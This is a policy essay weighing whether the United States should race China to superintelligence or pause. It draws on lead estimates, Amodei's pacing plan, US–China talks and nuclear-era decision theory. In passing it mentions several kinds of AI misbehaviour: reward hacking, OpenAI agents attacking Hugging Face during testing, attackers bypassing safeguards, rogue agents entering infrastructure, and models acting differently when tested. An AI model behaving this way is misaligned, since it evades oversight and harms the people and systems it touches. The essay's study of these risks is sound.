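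Shih's argument is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese project would be reckless. It is a weaker reason to expect one to be safer, because a strong motive to stop a dangerous system helps only if somebody recognizes the danger in time.

### How far apart can the two risks be?

Carelessness raises the risk of losing control only by the chance that care would decide the outcome. Suppose there is a 60% chance that any developer would manage alignment, a 10% chance that nobody would, and a 30% chance that only careful developers would. A careful developer then has a 10% risk of losing control, and a careless one has a 40% risk. Under these assumptions, China's risk could be at most 30 points higher than that of a careful American project, however reckless China was.

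The two countries' risks are linked because their developers train similar models with similar methods and run into similar faults. One is reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Concordia AI has described DeepSeek's efforts to reduce it in agents, and American laboratories struggle with it too. Safeguards are also unreliable across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass them about half the time given ten attempts.

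Copying links the two countries' risks more directly. According to *China AI Startup Pulse*, Anthropic has warned that Chinese firms sent Claude millions of queries to train their own models on its answers. A copy made this way might pick up some of the original's flaws as well as its abilities, but its makers would still have to build their own monitoring and safeguards. If a spy stole the model itself, China would have the same system as the United States, with the same hidden faults and probably fewer people who understood how its developers had trained it.

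Safety research can spread between rivals. If an American laboratory publishes a better way to detect deception by AI systems, Chinese developers can use it too, which reduces the risk in both countries. So someone who is frightened mainly by Chinese carelessness should want American companies to share their safety methods with China, as long as those methods don't also make AI more capable.

The link also matters if both countries build superintelligence. Suppose each has a 20% chance of losing control of its system. If the two risks are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one country loses control and a 4% chance that both do. If the two always lose control together, both figures are 20%. Linked risks make it less likely that either country loses control, but they also weaken the hope that an obedient American superintelligence would protect us from a rogue Chinese one.

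Under equal pressure, one of the three leading American companies would probably be somewhat less likely than a leading Chinese company to lose control of a superintelligence. The grades and tests support this, but they don't show whether the difference is two percentage points or twenty, and it might disappear if the American winner were xAI. In the worked example, racing is justified on safety grounds alone only if China's risk is more than five times that of a careful American project, and the grades and tests provide no evidence of a difference that large.

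Racing would also make the American project less careful. In the worked example, a hurried American project has a 30% risk of catastrophe, the same as a Chinese project has if the United States pauses. An American who argues for racing on the grounds that American developers are more careful has to show that they would still be more careful in a hurry.

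## Would a pause hand the rival the lead?

A pause might make an American project safer and still be a mistake if it let China build superintelligence first. In the worked example, racing was slightly better than pausing if a pause halved the American chance of coming first, but pausing was better if it cut that chance by a quarter.

How much a pause would help China depends on how far ahead the United States is and how quickly China would catch up during it. If China is seven months behind, a seven-month pause wouldn't necessarily let it draw level, because some of its progress comes from copying American models. It also matters whether China is trying to build superintelligence at all, or only good AI products.

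### How large is the lead?

Most estimates put China four to nine months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It added that China's lag might be growing to nine months.

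Two months earlier China had seemed much closer. In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would have taken the lead in about a year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record.

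Some of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. A 3% gap in test scores could represent many months of progress, because scores bunch together on a test that is easy for most strong models. Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September on LiveBench, a set of tests, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The same article cites a US government evaluation from April that put another DeepSeek model about eight months behind. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, the leading American model scored 65 in late November and the leading Chinese model scored 47, but the company had recently changed its tests, so we can't tell how much of that gap is new.

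Release dates also distort the comparison. Epoch counts from the day a model becomes public, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Mozilla's lower figure also deserves some caution because Mozilla campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

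The United States is much further ahead in computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, IFP thinks this should put the United States about 13 months ahead. It estimates that China recovers about half of that lead through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

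Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives a smaller ratio because it compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use. It projects a ratio of about 6 to 1 in 2027, or 12 to 1 if Washington strictly enforces its export controls. By 2030 the ratio under strict controls could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China can make. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, was pessimistic about China's chipmaking in October 2025. He told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei's best chip combined two processors to roughly match the on-paper performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100, and that Huawei was probably stuck with an old manufacturing process.

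### How much of the lead would a pause cost?

If the United States stopped improving its AI for six months while China carried on at its usual speed, a four-month American lead would become a two-month Chinese lead, while a 12-month American lead would shrink to six months.

But China's usual speed depends partly on the United States. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, buy training data a few months late for a fraction of the price, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

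Suppose that following the United States halves the lag China would have if it worked alone. If the American lead is four months, China working alone would be eight months behind. A six-month pause would cut that to two months, and following would halve it to one, so the United States would still lead by a month. If the lead is 12 months, the pause would cut China's lag working alone from 24 months to 18, and the United States would still lead by nine.

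| American lead before a six-month pause | If China makes all its progress alone | If following closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **4 months** | China leads by 2 months | United States leads by 1 month |
| **12 months** | United States leads by 6 months | United States leads by 9 months |

On these assumptions, each month of pausing would shorten the lead by only half a month, and China would take the lead once its own work caught up. With ChinaTalk's figures, that would take 13 or 14 months, about twice as long as the visible gap.

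Stopping the copying would not change that date. If the United States cut China off completely, its lead would grow to about 13 months, but each month of pausing would then shorten it by a full month. The benefit would be a wider lead in the meantime, with the United States seven months ahead after a six-month pause instead of three and a half.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States. They think people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like if Americans slowed down. Their list of American help includes smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models to do research. The last of these is a problem for the simple calculation above, since Chinese researchers could keep using the American models they already had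 during a pause, and their own work might speed up.

The calculation also assumes that AI improves at a steady rate. If Chinese systems started to automate AI research during an American pause, China might make several years' worth of today's progress in months. A pause late in the race could therefore reduce the American lead far more than one of the same length now. IFP's estimate of how much distillation helps is also uncertain because it relies on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments.

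The United States could also slow down without stopping. If it gave up half its computing power, its advantage would fall from 16:1 to 8:1. A 16:1 advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead and each doubling adds the same amount, the United States would lose a little over three months of that lead.

Laboratories could also keep building at full speed but test each new model for an extra six months before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, this might not shrink their lead at all, because Chinese developers would have to wait six more months for something new to copy. But it would do less for safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a later release wouldn't have prevented the attack.

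Ordinary safety rules would cause even less delay. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2025 that they would hardly affect the race with China. He guessed that the rules safety advocates would ask for next, including independent audits and checks on the location of chips, would add "maybe another 1%" to costs. If a 1% cost is equivalent to having 1% less computing power, it would set the United States back by a day or two.

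Some of those readers thought his estimate was much too low. One said that checking the location of chips would mean re-engineering how companies sell them and run data centres. Even if the rules cost 20%, the same conversion gives a loss of only about a month. Another reader noted that some safety advocates want to cap training runs at the computing power used for the last generation of models. A cap would hold companies back more as they built more data centres, so no fixed percentage would describe its effect. Alexander's figure is a good answer to people who oppose audits because of China, but it doesn't measure how much a pause would shrink the lead.

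### Can a country slow down without losing its lead?

Amodei tried to design a slowdown that would keep the United States in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
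2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology.

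The second step has a limit, which Amodei describes in a passage quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he says, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and distillation.

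The lead looks too short for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes to gain. If China needs 13 months to catch up on its own, a one-year delay would use up nearly all the lead, and a two-year delay would put China well ahead. So either China has to slow down as well or the lead has to grow. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic has said is achievable, would cover a one-year delay but probably not a two-year delay.

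Aschenbrenner's plan to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety has the same difficulty. It would leave the United States 18 months ahead, but today's lead is about seven months. A six-month pause would leave a lead of one to four months, depending on how much China's progress relies on following the United States.

Stricter export controls could extend the American lead. Rhodium expects them to double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, which would add about three months to the lead by IFP's conversion. In November, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed releases since then because it has fewer chips.

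American companies have also made their models harder to copy. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the code and most of the model's actions, and Chinese developers can train on both.

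China can also retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing could restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres depend on Chinese components. A government's desire for the largest possible lead may conflict with other parts of its policy towards China.

Supporters of racing see the plan as, in Leavy's phrase, a gift to China. Their worry is partly justified, because the plan depends on slowing down by no more than the lead, and estimates of the lead range from four months to nine. A government that believed it had nine months and gave up eight would fall behind if the true figure was four. Alberto, however, thinks China is too far behind for the plan to endanger American dominance. That view was reasonable in September and looks better after the autumn's figures, but the figures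 could change again by spring.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing AI development, but when Qian asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. Qian notes that for a year benchmarks have consistently put China behind, yet people still talk as if it were about to win. Qian thinks they mistake its ambitions for achievements and treat its strength in other areas as evidence of strength in frontier AI.

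The goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify when to start slowing down, which is a serious problem for any plan to use a lead that way. If Amodei named a number, such as slowing down once the lead reached 12 months, critics could at least check whether the United States had kept its word.

Bauschard worries about the opposite danger, that the United States might get the lead it wants. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Chinese leaders could see a large American lead as "a closing window", and a lead meant to allow time for safety would then make war more likely.

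Amodei has since made his proposal more specific without changing the limit. In Part 2, published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first and developers can build it safely. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. He also wants talks with China to continue while the export controls stay in place.

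### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help start one. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues came to a similar view of China's intentions.

Official policy mostly supports them. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 aimed to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, and set targets for how widely people would use it by 2027 and 2030. A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine who ruled the world would presumably care more about building it than about spreading AI through the economy.

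China has also avoided buying Nvidia's H200, a better chip than any Huawei makes, in order to develop a domestic industry, even though Trump has been willing to sell it. If Chinese leaders thought that the next two years would decide the AI race, they should have bought every H200 they could get. Avoiding the chip makes sense for a country preparing for decades of competition. It would also make sense if Chinese leaders expected superintelligence, but not until the late 2030s, or feared that Washington would cut off the supply at the worst moment.

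Some Chinese companies are openly more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu may have exaggerated, but American executives have similar motives and people often take them at their word.

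ChinaTalk also describes a campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with an American model, focusing on software engineering and long tasks. These are the skills an AI would need to help build its successor. China's commerce ministry dismisses American accusations about distillation as groundless and says many AI companies use the technique. Even if the accusations are true, they show only that Alibaba wants to catch up, which it would want for commercial reasons anyway.

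This commercial motive may be enough to make a pause risky, because a company that only wants to sell coding assistants will still improve its models while its American competitors wait. Beijing's intentions matter more for what happens next. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence might still let its companies move towards it, but it would be less likely to spend a large share of the national budget on getting there first, and it might be more willing to stop if the danger became clear.

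Beijing's response to Amodei was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and the commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

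This is weak evidence that China means to race. Amodei had asked Washington to deprive China of chips and keep it permanently behind, and even a Chinese government terrified of superintelligence would have objected to that. He didn't propose a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, so the response to his essay doesn't show whether China would accept one.

### What have the two governments agreed?

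About ten days after that exchange, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American side called these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and that the White House said they would meet by November.

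On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. The channel's usefulness will depend on things such as what counts as an incident and who answers calls. If rogue American agents got into Chinese infrastructure, a good channel might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack.

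Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to keep AI under human control. Trump said at the summit that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that the United States would oppose any "globalist" AI regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

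Neither government has agreed to slow down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, a comfortable lead may help diplomacy even though it alarms the other side.

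The agreements are small, but they count against the claim that Beijing would never cooperate on AI safety. They are much weaker evidence that it would accept a pause, because Xi gave up nothing that a country racing to superintelligence would need, and Trump, who says he wants to win, agreed to the same terms.

### Have countries misjudged their rivals before?

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But by 1942 the German authorities had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research programme. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved.

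It is hard to blame the Americans for racing in 1942, when underestimating Germany might have given Hitler the bomb. But once it turned out that Germany was not racing, the Manhattan Project could have paused without any risk of losing to it. Instead, the work continued almost undisturbed. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the reason for the project had gone. The United States went on to drop the bomb on Japan, which had never been close to building one.

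Americans made a similar mistake about missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

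Washington has also made the opposite error of underestimating a rival. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb test was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its spies had copied much of the American design, so it was another follower that would have been further behind if it had relied on its own work.

The missile gap disappeared once analysts could count launchers from space. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Satellite images can reveal a Chinese data centre, but not what its chips are training.

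## How should one choose when nobody knows the probabilities?

No one has ever built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often one escapes its builder's control. Guesses at the probability of extinction range from Jensen Huang's zero to Marcus Williams's 70%. The expected value formula favours racing if the probability is near the bottom of that range and pausing if it is near the top, so a government could get the answer it wanted by choosing its expert.

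Governments faced a similar choice in the nuclear age. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons and risk a war that might end humanity, or give them up and risk Soviet domination. Nobody could measure either risk, and philosophers argued for decades about how to decide anyway.

### Was Communist rule worse than nuclear war?

In April 1958 the American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist, published "A Foreign Policy for Survival" in the *New Leader*, an anti-Communist magazine. He mainly criticized Bertrand Russell, who had said that if the Soviet Union refused any reasonable agreement on nuclear disarmament, the West should disarm alone, even if the Communists then took over the world. The two men were still arguing in July, when the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

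Russell's main point was that tyranny, unlike extinction, can end. In *Trafalgar Square*, a chapter of his autobiography, he recalls arguing that nobody knows the future, which may be far better than the past as long as people survive. He gave the example of Genghis Khan, whose reign he considered horrible, and Kublai Khan, whose reign he considered admirable, though only a generation separated them. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, and that choosing survival because it leaves room for hope was not a logical argument, though he thought most people would find it convincing.

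The argument is better than he made it sound. Someone who doesn't know how a tyranny will turn out has to allow some chance that it will improve, and there is no such chance after extinction. The argument fails only if the risk that the tyranny would be worse than no human life at all outweighs the chance that it will improve.

Hook replied that Russell had misdescribed the choice. Moscow would demand surrender if it knew the West preferred surrender to war, but a West that was ready to fight would probably avoid both. Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives, because the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under controls. He also doubted that surrender would save anyone, and warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". Communist powers could still fight each other, as Soviet and Chinese troops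 did on their border in 1969.

That warning applies to AI as well, since a country that pauses could still be destroyed if its rival lost control of a superintelligence. Hook's faith in deterrence is harder to apply. A nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy for decades without anyone firing it, but a country can win a race to superintelligence only by building one, which creates the danger of losing control of it.

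Russell was right that Soviet tyranny could end. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and the Soviet Union collapsed two years later. But if it had ruled the whole world, its citizens would have had no richer West to envy, and it might have lasted much longer.

### What if a government can only rank the dangers?

Gregory Kavka's *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980) describes the nuclear dilemma as a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival superpower. Kavka supposed that a government could tell which disaster was worse and which was more likely, but had no reliable figures for how bad or how likely each was. He called this two-dimensional uncertainty.

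Expected utility theory, which the worked example uses, can't be applied without those figures, but it still has defenders. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, argues that we should choose whatever has the greatest expected utility, so a small chance of a great disaster may matter more than anything else. He is writing about climate change, and says we have to judge how bad the disaster would be to find out whether that small chance matters most. Kavka thought a government couldn't make that judgement precisely.

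Another rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But ignoring probabilities leads to strange results. Suppose deterrence carried a one-in-a-billion risk of nuclear war, while disarmament made war impossible and Soviet rule certain. Following maximin would mean disarming and accepting Soviet rule to avoid that tiny risk. In the AI race, maximin wouldn't favor either racing or pausing, because both could end in extinction.

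More refined precautionary rules have problems too. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for good decisions. Defenders of the principle replied that it was meant for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities or can compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to those cases.

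Under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, a government facing two-dimensional uncertainty should choose the option with the lowest total probability of disaster, even if the disaster it risks is the worse one. Kavka compared the choice to that of a patient whose disease may paralyse him and whose only treatment may kill him. If the patient considers both outcomes disastrous, and the treatment is less likely to kill him than the disease is to paralyse him, taking the treatment seems reasonable. Kavka concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible, because he thought Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence.

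The principle also favours racing in the worked example. Since it needs only a ranking, the figures here serve to show how it works.

| | Catastrophe | Rival in control | Any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| **Racing** | 32% | 12% | 44% |
| **Racing, if it raises one's own risk to 50%** | 48% | 12% | 60% |

Pausing would have the lower total only if it had more than about a 31% chance of leading both sides to hold off, assuming that mutual restraint avoided both disasters.

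In the last row, racing more than doubles the chance of catastrophe, but Kavka's principle still favors it because the total chance of the two disasters is four points lower than for pausing. Minimizing that total treats the disasters as equally bad, which sets v, the value of a rival's victory, at zero. So the principle, which was supposed to work without a figure for v, implicitly uses one. This does little harm in the patient's case if he thinks paralysis is nearly as bad as death, but more if one disaster kills everyone and the other leaves most people alive.

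McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, defends a competing principle. A policy is better if it makes the very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad one more likely, provided the second change is not significantly greater than the first and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. In the last row of the table, pausing instead of racing cuts the risk of catastrophe by 26 points and raises the chance of a rival's victory by 30 points. These changes are similar in size, so McMahan's principle favours pausing. In the original example the changes are 10 and 30 points, so the principle does not support pausing.

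McMahan also points out that a ranking of probabilities may not be enough to apply Kavka's principle. Kavka compared the main danger of each policy, but each also has a lesser one. The Soviets might dominate the West despite deterrence, and nuclear war might break out despite disarmament. If war under disarmament was less likely than domination under deterrence, the two comparisons would support different policies, and only numerical probabilities could show which policy had the lower total risk of disaster.

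In the worked example, both comparisons favour racing. Catastrophe after racing (32%) is less likely than a rival's victory after pausing (42%), and a rival's victory after racing (12%) is less likely than catastrophe after pausing (22%). But Geoffrey Irving, who puts the risk of AI killing everyone at about 50%, might reject the first comparison, as might someone who doubts that China is trying to build superintelligence. Kavka's principle requires confidence in the ranking of the probabilities, and AI experts disagree about the ranking as well as the numbers.

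Another difficulty is that the principle doesn't specify which outcomes are bad enough to count as disasters. If an American victory had a 30% chance of ending in tyranny at home, and this counted as a disaster too, the total probability of disaster would rise to 61% for racing and 75% for pausing. Racing would still have the lower total, but by 14 points instead of 20. An analyst who leaves out domestic tyranny therefore makes racing look safer than it is.

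### What if we count the dead?

The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought a single ratio could settle whether nuclear deterrence was justified. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) describes an earlier comparison he made between the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fired, and the most likely one after American disarmament, in which only the Soviets did. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives are what matter most, deterrence is better only if a one-sided attack after disarmament is more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. Lackey didn't believe it was, so he concluded that deterrence was unjustified.

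Lackey's method needs less information than a full expected-utility calculation, but it still relies on estimates of the fifteenfold difference in deaths and of the most that deterrence could reduce the chance of attack. Kavka and the political theorist Russell Hardin both published criticisms of it. Counting deaths also leaves out much of what Hook feared, since people can live for a long time without freedom. Lackey considered nuclear blackmail in other work, but treated deaths as the primary effect.

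Counting only deaths weakens the case for racing. In the worked example, racing is worthwhile only if a rival's victory would be more than a third as bad as extinction. On Lackey's measure, the rival's rule would have to kill more than a third of humanity, or over 2.7 billion people. No government in history has killed that many. Someone who favours racing in this example therefore has to care a great deal about how people would live under the rival, or about how many might never be born.

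Lackey also objected on grounds that didn't depend on the total number of deaths. The nuclear powers had about a third of the world's people, and they exposed the other two-thirds to a risk of war and nuclear winter. He drew on the legal scholar George Fletcher's idea that imposing a risk on others is fair only if they can impose a similar one in return, as drivers do on one another. The non-nuclear countries couldn't, and the nuclear powers were working hard to prevent them from gaining that ability. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people, so an AI race between them would be even more one-sided. A pause could also endanger other countries, if it let a tyrant dominate them. But that is a reason to ask them which risk they would prefer, which neither Washington nor Beijing has done.

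A supporter of deterrence might answer that people have always risked their lives for freedom. McMahan replies that someone who risks death for their country usually expects the country to outlive them. People's willingness to risk their own lives doesn't show that they would risk everyone's death and the loss of all future generations.

### How small a risk did Arthur Compton accept?

Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, preferred Nazi slavery to the end of humanity, but he still worked on the atomic bomb. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell him that the heat of a bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen in the sea. The fusion would release more heat and might spread around the planet. They agreed that the work should continue while physicists calculated the danger.

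In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he had decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. If this was really the most risk he would accept to stop Hitler, he must have thought extinction far worse than a Nazi victory. Even if the American bomb reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by only one percentage point, the limit would mean that extinction was more than 3,000 times as bad. The median AI researcher's 10% estimate of the risk from AI is about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

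But the three-in-a-million figure may not be genuine. Nautilus notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The memoir doesn't give the figure, and in it Compton sets a stricter standard, that nobody should make the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, called the reported probability nonsense because ignition was "simply impossible".

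The physicists had compared the energy fusion would produce in hot air with the energy the air would lose. If the losses were greater at every temperature, the reaction would die out. Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602, which remained secret until 1973. They found that the losses would be greater even on generous assumptions about how hot a bomb could make the air. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, but the physicists had done the main calculations before the test. The three men still wanted more work done, because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

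Bethe was also more cautious in public soon after the war. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He may have been speaking as scientists usually do, but the difference between "extremely unlikely" and "impossible" matters when everyone's life is at stake. A calculation that puts the risk at zero may contain a mistake, and with a limit of three in a million, the chance of a mistake could easily exceed the risk the physicists were trying to rule out.

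The Manhattan Project's physicists had equations that could settle whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has equations like that for a superintelligence. AI developers can test a model, but a system that knows it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. By the standard in Compton's memoir, nobody should build superintelligence yet. That standard doesn't cover what to do about a rival who ignores it. The physicists never had to answer that question, because they found that the danger wasn't real.

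The Germans had heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg couldn't assure him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule. This suggests that even an exceptionally reckless enemy may prefer not to destroy the world, though it wasn't why Germany failed to build a bomb.

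### What if the tyranny could never end?

McMahan, like Russell, expected Soviet domination to end some day, but a superintelligent tyranny might not. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they call Aschenbrenner's fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, given how much superintelligence could do to coerce and manipulate people. Russell's example also depends on rulers dying. Kublai Khan could rule differently from Genghis Khan because Genghis had died, whereas a ruler whose goals were preserved in software might never have a real successor.

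This weakens Russell's argument without defeating it. We know that extinction is permanent, but we can only guess whether a superintelligent tyranny would be, because it would depend on technology that doesn't exist. Suppose a tyranny that eventually ended would be worth 0.9 on the earlier scale and one that never ended 0.2. In the worked example, pausing would then be better if the tyranny had more than a two-thirds chance of ending. A chance that high seems unlikely if Aschenbrenner is right about obedient robots, but plausible if one believes that every regime eventually makes a fatal mistake.

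McMahan also has an argument that doesn't depend on the tyranny ending. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he observes that Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so that in time everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't complain that the takeover had made them worse off. We might still have reason to prevent the takeover, but McMahan thinks it must matter more that future people exist, provided their lives are worth living. Lives under a permanent tyranny could be worth living. But if most were miserable, the tyranny's permanence would multiply the misery, and McMahan's argument would no longer favour survival.

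Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if we can't undo a decision and expect to learn more about its consequences, keeping our options open has a value of its own. Suppose the risk from building superintelligence is either 2% or 80%, and each seems equally likely. If we build now, the average risk is 41%. If we could find out which it is through a year of research, we could wait and build only if the risk is 2%. The chance of catastrophe would then be 1%, but there would be a 50% chance that we'd have to do without superintelligence.

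This is a strong argument for a mutual pause, which the two sides can end whenever they like. It is a weaker argument for a unilateral pause, because the rival might build superintelligence in the meantime and the pausing country might never get another chance. The option stays open only as long as the lead lasts, perhaps 13 or 14 months if ChinaTalk is right about how slowly China would progress alone. Waiting also has value only if somebody uses the time to learn something.

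A country might learn how its rival would respond. McMahan suggested that before giving up its nuclear weapons, the United States could cut its arsenal to the minimum needed to deter an attack and see what the Soviets did. A short, public slowdown could test China in a similar way. If Chinese developers slowed down too, a longer pause would look safer, and if they didn't, the United States could speed up again after losing only part of its lead. The slowdown would have to last long enough for outsiders to notice a response. Since Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, Chinese companies might also slow down even if Beijing had not decided to reciprocate.

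## Does each side do best by racing, whatever the other does?

Testing whether China would reciprocate a slowdown makes sense only if its choice depends on what the United States does. Many supporters of racing think China would race either way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes a commenter who says, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." According to the post, this view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

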